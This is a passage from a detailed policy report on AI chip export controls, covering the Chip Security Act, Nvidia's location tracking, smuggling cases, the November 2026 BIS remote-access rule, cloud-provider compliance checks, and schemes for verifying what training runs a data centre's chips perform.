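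The draft also requires licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or shows signs of tampering. This duty gives sellers little reason to look for such problems. The draft partly addresses this by letting the department keep its own record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs to keep that record up to date.

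Under the bill's July 2025 wording, nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely. Supporters often describe the bill as banning kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs it, writes that its text explicitly forbids backdoors. The wording is weaker than a ban, because a manufacturer could still add such a mechanism voluntarily. BIS could not use the Act to switch off a chip found in the wrong country, so the chip would keep working, though BIS could investigate, prosecute or refuse the buyer further licences. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year under which a chip would need a valid licence to run.

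The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The defence bill that the House later passed contained no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Senate's version did (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), and the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. People close to the talks told the journalist Eastland that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to go into the final package, and that the text had changed only minimally. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the package and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence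 bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

Eastland describes the coming requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps both options, the strength of the check will depend largely on what the Commerce Department accepts as monitoring, since a signed and timed reply every hour is a much stronger check than a spreadsheet once a year.

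### Nvidia as seller and checker

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives said that of course they could track them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account, along with his admission that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

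Nvidia's own products support Foster's claim that the technology exists. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes the location feature as an optional update that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia-run servers. According to The Decoder, the feature is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, which would usually be enough to identify a country. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could estimate location but did not say whether this would help against smuggling.

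On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for certain overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. They must use it to verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips.

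The association's objection now makes sense only in a narrower form. Nvidia can locate the chips of a customer who installs the software and leaves it alone. It has not shown publicly that the software works against a customer who tries to deceive it, and the association could fairly call that untested. Few people will know whether it does until an independent team with physical access to the chips tries to break it.

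The tool's limited coverage is a bigger weakness. The Commerce Department approved almost nine times as many chips for China alone as the tool covers worldwide, and the new requirement applies only to some specialised cloud providers. A shell company that buys servers from a distributor and then disappears would never install the software. Nvidia could also lose business by reporting a breach, since it would be reporting its own customers. The Commerce Department's audits are therefore the most important part of the announcement, provided officials receive the raw timings and not just Nvidia's conclusions.

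### Who noticed the smuggling

Smugglers usually start with a legal sale, and the exporter's paperwork for it can be accurate. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

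In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. That month the Justice Department accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If the charges are true, prosecutors acted only after a very large quantity of chips had been diverted. By October, diversion on that scale was more than an allegation, because a broker had pleaded guilty in New York in a case over $2.5 billion of diverted Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

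Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, about a year after the case moved, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. Almost four weeks before the listing, the Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese agent with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive.

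El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that this former executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Both this and the spying are allegations, and China denies the spying. Megaspeed says it obeys export law and will cooperate. The checker apparently noticed in good time, and the delay came afterwards. A location signal would have given the agents better evidence but would not have made the department act on it.

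Both cases became public through prosecutors, agents and reporters. Outsiders have found other signs of smuggling in data collected for other purposes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers and identified three routes: purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, shipments through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and chains of shell companies. Some of the more valuable shipments had suspiciously round prices and no recorded weight or insurance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The method picks up only records that name the chip. C4ADS traced $13.4 million of chips through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, a tiny fraction of the amounts in the court cases.

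In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which need a licence for export to China, behind internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The operators had left a monitoring tool publicly accessible. Lava warned that traffic can pass through a Chinese address while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its finding did not prove any violation. Lava had also found a flaw that let an attacker crash the same monitoring tool, which lends some support to the objection in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features would make chips less secure. Any program that answers outside messages gives attackers a possible target, but one that only signs a random number exposes much less than a full monitoring system.

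The researcher Will Depue found that finished models can carry traces of the type of chip used to train them. Developers begin training by filling a model with pseudorandom numbers, and the type of chip affects how those numbers are arranged. Some of the pattern can survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that Depue exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of one DeepSeek model's initial values on a B300 but could not do so on an older H100. He found marks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, in six models from four Chinese companies. His method was also right about 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Such traces are good evidence of the type of chip but not of where it was, because a Chinese company might have rented it abroad. They can also be found only after the developer has trained and published the model.

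### How many chips, and how many officials

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate of about 140,000 advanced chips in 2024. These would have provided 10 per cent of the country's capacity for training models and 6 per cent of its capacity for running them, though higher estimates reach 40 and 30 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware, the research institute Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one per cent.

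Nvidia's figure covers only the smuggling that investigators have uncovered and taken to court, so it would stay low even if they missed nearly all of it. The researchers' figures also include estimates of undetected smuggling, and their wide ranges reflect how uncertain those estimates are. The $2.5 billion case alone makes it hard to believe that smuggling is negligible, but it does not establish whether the share is a tenth or a third.

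BIS has too few people to settle the question by inspection. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staffing shortages and licensing bottlenecks at the agency. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that more licensed trade requires more resources to monitor it, so every new licence with conditions adds to the agency's work. The Chip Security Act would help little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would lead to $12 million of spending between 2026 and 2031, or roughly $2 million a year. That would pay for ten officials if each cost $200,000 and none of the money went to equipment.

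Timed signals may help most in deciding where to send the few officials available. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect system would help BIS by giving it an early sign of suspicious activity. If 500 chips at one site stopped responding on the same day, an official could ask questions within a week, while the importer could still be found.

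## Conditions on renting computing power

A customer on another continent can rent a chip that stays exactly where its exporter declared it. Because no goods cross a border, neither customs records nor timed location signals will reveal the rental. The company that runs the chips is best placed to notice it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud providers to check compliance. Governments already use airlines in a similar way, requiring them to keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to board some passengers.

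### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers protect their customers' models against theft, keep records of who used which chips, compare those records with what customers have told the regulator, and cut off customers who break the rules. They call these roles securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

If a law required developers to notify the government before training a model above some compute limit, the cloud provider would ask for proof of notification before renting out enough chips for such a run. If a customer said it planned to train several small models instead, the provider would later check that claim against its usage records and report any mismatch. Spot checks might be enough for less risky activities, so the provider wouldn't have to monitor every customer constantly. A regulator with evidence of an unreported model could also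 ask the provider to investigate a particular customer.

Cloud providers could do some of these jobs now, because they already keep billing records and suspend accounts. Their ordinary security probably stops opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government. Providers also can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A ban on hosting unlicensed models would therefore be much harder to enforce than a ban on serving unlicensed companies.

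In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme, drawing on the rules for banks, to identify customers who want access to large amounts of compute. Few customers can use enough chips to train a leading model, so Heim and colleagues think providers could examine each one closely. Banks do this for risky clients through enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the client.

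Executive Order 14110, since revoked, led the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, but no domestic ones. Critics said this would do little to stop hackers, invade privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues propose checking only the largest customers, but including domestic ones, because a domestic company can also build a dangerous model.

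### What the operator can see

Heim and colleagues spoke to large and small companies and read their privacy policies to find out what providers record. The table summarises what they found.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented and hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
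| Power use and traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and on what kind of job | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | The kind of job, and a closer estimate of its size | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What the job is | The provider normally cannot see these |

Records of who customers are are the easiest to fake, and records of how much computing power they use are the hardest. This is a problem for export controls, which depend mainly on the customer's identity. Login records can help, since a customer that claims to be Brazilian but works Beijing office hours should attract attention. But login times would not expose a shell company in Singapore or Malaysia, because both countries share China's time zone.

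Chip-hours let an operator put an upper limit on a job's computation even if it knows nothing else about the job. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 2,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 5.2 × 10^24 operations, with every chip running at peak speed throughout. That rules out a training run of 10^25 FLOP on those chips in that month. A total above 10^25 wouldn't prove that such a run took place, because the customer may have trained many small models instead of one big one, answered users' requests, or left the chips idle for half the time. Power readings can help detect idle chips, since a working chip draws far more power than an idle one, though power use doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done.

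A customer could also train a model for a few weeks with one provider and then switch to another, so that neither records a total above the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a very large cluster stands out even when a customer rents it only briefly.

### Recognising a training run

In 2024, large training runs typically used tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet until the run ended. A provider could look for these features by hand or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories, to do it.

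Heim and colleagues cite a classifier by Weiss and colleagues (2022) that told ten AI model architectures apart with 95 per cent accuracy, on a data set of more than 3,000 jobs recorded at MIT. Spotting a large training run among everything else a cloud provider hosts is a different task. In this kind of research, the people who built the data sets had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Other researchers have reached similar accuracy with measurements of power use alone, but for the same reasons their results are weak evidence of how a classifier would perform against a customer who deliberately changes a job's usage pattern.

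Even a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate could lead a provider to report innocent customers to the government. Suppose the provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year, and ten of them are training runs that the law requires it to report. The classifier would find nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

For this reason, Heim and colleagues would use the classifier only to decide which customers to question. The provider would first list the chip clusters large enough for a leading model and record how known jobs behave on them. It would then verify the identity of any customer who wants such a cluster, ask what it is for, and compare the answer with the classifier's result. If the two disagreed, or if the result was uncertain, a person would follow up. A customer who lies consistently and accepts a slower run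 to disguise the job might still get through. But the loss of speed grows with the size of the run, so disguise is least attractive for the largest models.

### The November 2026 rule

The US rental rule relies much more on the customer's identity than on the computing job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order, but the chips are the same.

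An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will use its chips to give companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), added up across all the chips involved. The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. BIS decides on applications case by case.

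The limit of about 750 H100s is low. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. BIS never enforced that Biden-era framework and has now rescinded it. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. A rule with this limit therefore covers many customers far too small to train a leading model.

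It is less clear whose rentals an operator must add together. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the combined access of all covered companies at a data centre, while the National Law Review describes access by "a company". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 400 H100s at the same site, they would exceed the limit on the first reading but not on the second. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will count their rentals together.

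The limit also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two of its buildings if it runs the buildings as one system.

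### Behind and beyond the customer

The rule classifies a customer by its ultimate parent, so a Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The operator must also check for direct and indirect "ownership or control" by people or companies in the listed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as requiring more than a search for the legal parent, since a shareholder can control a company without owning most of it. Company registers often list a company's shareholders but seldom identify who makes its decisions.

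The operator must also check whom its customer serves. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's introduction extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for, or supplies them to, a company from a listed one. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and sells its finished model to a retailer in Shanghai. The operator's records show the start-up, the chips and the hours, but not the retailer. The operator can learn about the retailer only from the start-up, which may lose access to the chips if it answers truthfully.

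The exporter is supposed to obtain the data centre's customer records before the sale, but lawyers disagree about what happens if the data centre won't provide them. Holland & Knight share WilmerHale's stricter reading, under which BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, so the refusal is enough to require a licence. The National Law Review shares Jones Day's milder reading, under which the exporter could still go ahead if other evidence settled its doubts. Either way, the exporter has to judge records that the data centre compiled about its own customers.

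An operator that starts renting more than the limit to covered companies after the chips are delivered must get a licence itself, even if somebody else imported them. An exporter that sells chips without a licence must tell the buyer about this requirement. Data centres that were serving such companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. BIS may have little direct power over a foreign operator, but it can make it much harder for that operator to buy more chips.

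BIS also now requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, though BIS's summary names only the first five countries. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to check operators as well.

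### Whether BIS may regulate a rental

BIS previously held that cloud computing capacity fell outside the export regulations. It issued this advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that a cloud provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

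BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to technologies such as AI chips. Congress describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, which makes it harder to argue that BIS had that authority all along. The bill had some support from both parties but was not law by 18 November 2026. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, supporters will have to introduce it again.

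BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and it has a fair case for new shipments, because the licence applies to the export of a chip and existing rules already restrict exports made "for" Chinese companies. Its case looks weakest when a data centre changes customers, which the rule treats as a "transfer" within the country even though the chip stays in the same rack and has the same owner. WilmerHale doubt that BIS clearly has authority for every part of the rule, and Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable. If a court struck down only the part about later changes of customer, exporters would still have to check a data centre before selling to it, but the operator could then take on new Chinese customers with much less legal risk.

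The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. If the firm is right, the Bureau, already short of staff, has to enforce a rule it may not have wanted.

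### One customer, three operators

Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s from each of three operators whose data centres are not connected. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. Each operator therefore sees 300 × 15,800 = 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, although the customer's total of 14.2 million TPP is well over it.

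The rule probably does not count the three rentals together, because three competitors that share a customer are not running their data centres "as a unified whole". This is less certain if the customer itself connects the three groups of chips and runs one job across them, because the definition of linked data centres includes digital links. But each operator would then have to find out what its customer had built elsewhere. Heavy, regular traffic to another data centre would be a clue, and operators already measure the data entering and leaving their clusters.

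An older rule might apply instead. BIS says its existing controls require a licence if chips go to a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the centre's computing power. If one of the three operators had only 500 H100s, the customer would be using 60 per cent of them. Spreading a rental over small data centres can therefore break this rule even when each part is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

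Several parties could try to add up the rentals, but each has only some of the records:

- **The chip supplier** could compare the customer lists if it had sold to all three operators and each had named its tenants. If the operators bought their servers from different companies, no single exporter would have all three lists.
- **BIS** would receive no licence application for any of the three rentals if each operator believed it was under the limit. Its new monthly reports cover sales of chips to American-owned companies in five countries and don't list everyone who later rents time on them.
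- **The host government** could ask operators directly. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That would reveal undeclared capacity but not the tenants, and the three operators might be in three different countries.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report in a standard form so that somebody can combine the reports. For the BIS limit, this could mean a confidential register to which operators report every tenant above, say, 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s. Each entry would need to name the tenant's ultimate parent. Otherwise a company could rent through three subsidiaries and appear as three small customers. No such register exists today, and one that only American allies joined would miss rentals elsewhere.

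Splitting a job between operators becomes harder as the job grows. At 40 per cent utilisation, a company would need about 29,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. To keep each rental below 750 chips, it would have to rent from 39 unconnected operators and then train one model across all their sites, which is slower and technically difficult. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each copy can answer its own users without contacting the others. BIS says it is concerned with both training and running advanced models, but a limit on each data centre works better against training.

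### Whether an operator would report its customer

So far, this section has assumed that an operator that notices a breach will report it. But reporting a tenant could mean losing its business. At $1.80 per chip per hour, the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a tenant with 700 H100s pays about $11 million a year, and one with 10,000 pays about $158 million. A large cloud company can afford to lose the smaller customer, but a small cloud company may have borrowed money to buy the chips and have nobody else to rent them to.

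Under the November rule, an operator that serves covered companies without a licence may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. This threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Heim and colleagues show that providers can collect the relevant records, but that is not evidence that a provider would use them against a major customer. Regulators could make this more likely by fining operators that fail to report and protecting those that report in good faith from lawsuits, as many countries do for banks.

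Some data centre operators may be involved in smuggling themselves. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected smuggling. If the suspicions are correct, a rule that relied on Megaspeed to check its customers would have depended on a company that was itself breaking the law.

Other operators are themselves the developers that the conditions are meant to limit. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues observe that most leading developers either own such facilities or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by using its own data centres. This would close a legal gap, but the check still wouldn't be independent, because the same managers would oversee both the training run and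 the report on it.

The BIS rule has a similar problem when an American cloud company ships chips to its own data centre abroad. BIS made no exception for American operators, so the company has to follow the rule. But it is then both the exporter that must demand the customer records and the operator that must provide them, so nobody is in a position to refuse an unconvincing answer. An outside auditor would have to do this, starting with billing records. Comparing those with the electricity supplier's meter readings would be useful, because the supplier has no stake in the answer and a large cluster that its owner describes as idle should not be drawing full power.

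### Keeping records without reading content

Cloud customers store trade secrets, medical records and private messages on providers' machines, so they have good reason to object if providers inspect that data for the government. Heim and colleagues agree that such inspection would be unacceptable. Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they must do so to keep the system working or comply with the law.

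Proponents say a provider can do most of the checking without opening customers' files, by counting chip-hours, measuring power use and establishing who owns each customer. The provider could give regulators summary figures on request and keep the detailed records confidential unless an investigation or a court case required them. Only customers with very large clusters would face closer checks, so a hospital that rents a few chips would notice no difference.

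This answers the objection about content better than the one about confidentiality. A competitor would want to know that a company has just rented 20,000 chips for three months, even without knowing what for. Detailed measurements of a job can also reveal something about the data in it, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Foreign governments may worry less about trade secrets than about an American agency learning who rents computing power in their country. If they respond by moving to providers outside American influence, the United States will no longer be able to monitor those customers at all.

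Records without content also can't settle every question that the November rule raises. BIS exempts computing power used for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because it sees no comparable threat to national security. According to WilmerHale, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

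A company that runs both a shopping site and an AI laboratory could claim the exemption for chips that it uses at night to train a language model. An operator might notice long stretches of steady work with little outside traffic, which is unusual for software that serves shoppers. But the company could reply that it was training a new version of its recommender, and records of chip-hours and power use might not disprove this. To establish that the chips were used only for the exempt purpose, someone would have to examine the job itself or get proof from the hardware of what was run.

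## Checking what the chips in a known data centre are doing

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, match their serial numbers to a list and read the electricity meter. But if the operator claims that the chips spent the year answering users' questions, these checks would not reveal that some had trained a new model instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. The operator must show that it ran the work it declared and that this work follows the rules. It must also show that it ran nothing else, which is harder because an accurate record of the declared work does not rule out undeclared work.

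### Logging a training run and repeating parts of it

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method for checking training runs that several later schemes have borrowed. It has five steps:

1. While a model trains, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory. The firmware also records a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anything in the copy were different.
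2. The developer keeps the copies and a transcript of the run, which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and saved versions of the whole model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer identifies the run that produced it and submits a hash of the transcript, so that it cannot change the transcript later.
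5. Both sides load the transcript into a small cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection. They repeat the training from one saved version to the next and check that the result is nearly the same.

The pauses must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy. The inspector repeats only short segments, since repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. The match can only be approximate because small differences in how the hardware calculates make even identical runs diverge. The developer's data and model stay inside the trusted cluster, and the inspector learns only whether the transcript matched and whether the run followed the rules.

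### What 300 checks can establish

If a share *f* of the entries in a log are false, the probability that *n* random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the entries in a log are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false entry. The chance is almost the same whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million.

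The calculation assumes that the operator has committed to its log before the inspector chooses what to check, and that every check of a false entry exposes it. If only half of such checks did, 300 checks would expose at least one false entry 78 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need about 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

Honest entries must also pass reliably. If ordinary hardware differences made 1 per cent of them fail, an honest operator would have the same 95 per cent chance of at least one failure as one who falsified 1 per cent of entries. Inspectors therefore need either a tolerance that honest work almost never exceeds or a second, more careful test before they accuse anyone.

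At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Even 1 per cent of that, 1.3 × 10^25, exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A run of 10^24 FLOP could be hidden by false entries in only 0.08 per cent of the same log, and an inspector would need about 3,800 checks to catch them. A drafter should therefore base the number of checks on the smallest job that the rule forbids.

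Most importantly, the calculation covers only logged work. If an operator leaves a job out, there is no false entry for a random check to find.

### How many chips to inspect

An operator can leave a job out of its log, but the chips that ran the job would still hold traces of it. Shavit therefore proposes taking the hashes from the chips themselves.

His example has each chip save a copy every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips that worked on a month-long run would hold at least one. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s used some of them for a run of 10^25 operations. At peak speed, the run would occupy 3.9 per cent of the chips for the month. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have a 3.7 per cent chance (0.039 × 0.95) of holding a copy from the run, and inspecting 62 chips would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one copy. Real runs fall short of peak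 speed, so they occupy more chips and are easier to detect.

A copy made before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. If that is too late, the regulator can have inspectors enforce a limit lower than the legal one.

For a worldwide scheme, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. A limit ten times lower would require about 2,300 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips,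 about twice Shavit's assumption, which would roughly double these figures if the chips were as fast as he assumed.

### Forged transcripts and exempt chips

The repeated segments prove little if a developer can forge a transcript that passes. Shavit adapted proof of learning, an earlier technique that lets a developer prove it trained a particular model, and later researchers found ways to fool the original version. His problem is harder because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. He left a secure and efficient test to future work. Three years later, Ansari still rated the method as needing research and development.

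Requiring every run to start from random numbers that the inspector can reproduce would stop a developer from passing off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what the chips will record. But committing to data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data does not exist beforehand. This is a serious gap because developers now spend more of their effort on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

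AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish it from AI work. Until somebody finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. His guarantee then applies only to the chips that the operator lets the inspector monitor. A drafter who accepts such an exemption should cap the number of exempt chips and require another check on them, because a company could otherwise use them for forbidden training.

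### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed existing proposals to find out how a state could check work on thousands of chips over several months. They describe six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own work | The checker may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
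| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | The checker estimates the total work done and compares it with the declared work | The technique has unsolved problems and probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches | It depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
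| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that any layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's failures. If three independent layers each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a breach, the chance of all three missing it would be about 3 per cent.

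The layers are less independent than this calculation requires. Network taps and power sensors both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse what they collect, so an operator who corrupted the cluster would defeat both. Likewise, a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also tell employees what to say in interviews. If two of the three layers always failed together, the chance of missing a breach would rise to 9 per cent.

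The sensors are meant to help find work missing from the log. If the power readings suggest that a cluster performed 10^27 operations but the declared jobs add up to only 8 × 10^26, the operator has to explain the difference. But the estimate has to be very accurate. An error of 5 per cent on a cluster of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to the output of 5,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, six times the EU's threshold. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

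Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that orders its own employees to cheat.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

An operator that trains a forbidden model usually wants to move it out of the data centre or sell access to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, proposes to make both difficult by recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world.

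Every connection would pass through a gateway, which hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the auditor. The operator stores the contents. The auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks whether it produces that data. An operator could try to hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of each data packet. To prevent this, the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts that could carry a message. Some of the replacement values must be random, and the two sides generate them jointly so that neither can choose them.

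Splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of what passes through the other's equipment. The operator can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered them. This removes the need for either side to trust a processor that the other designed, a problem most of the other hardware schemes have not solved.

Nobody has yet built the complete gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit-a-second links common at the edge of a data centre. Other teams have built equipment that cleans traffic at full speed, so engineering work can probably close this gap. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

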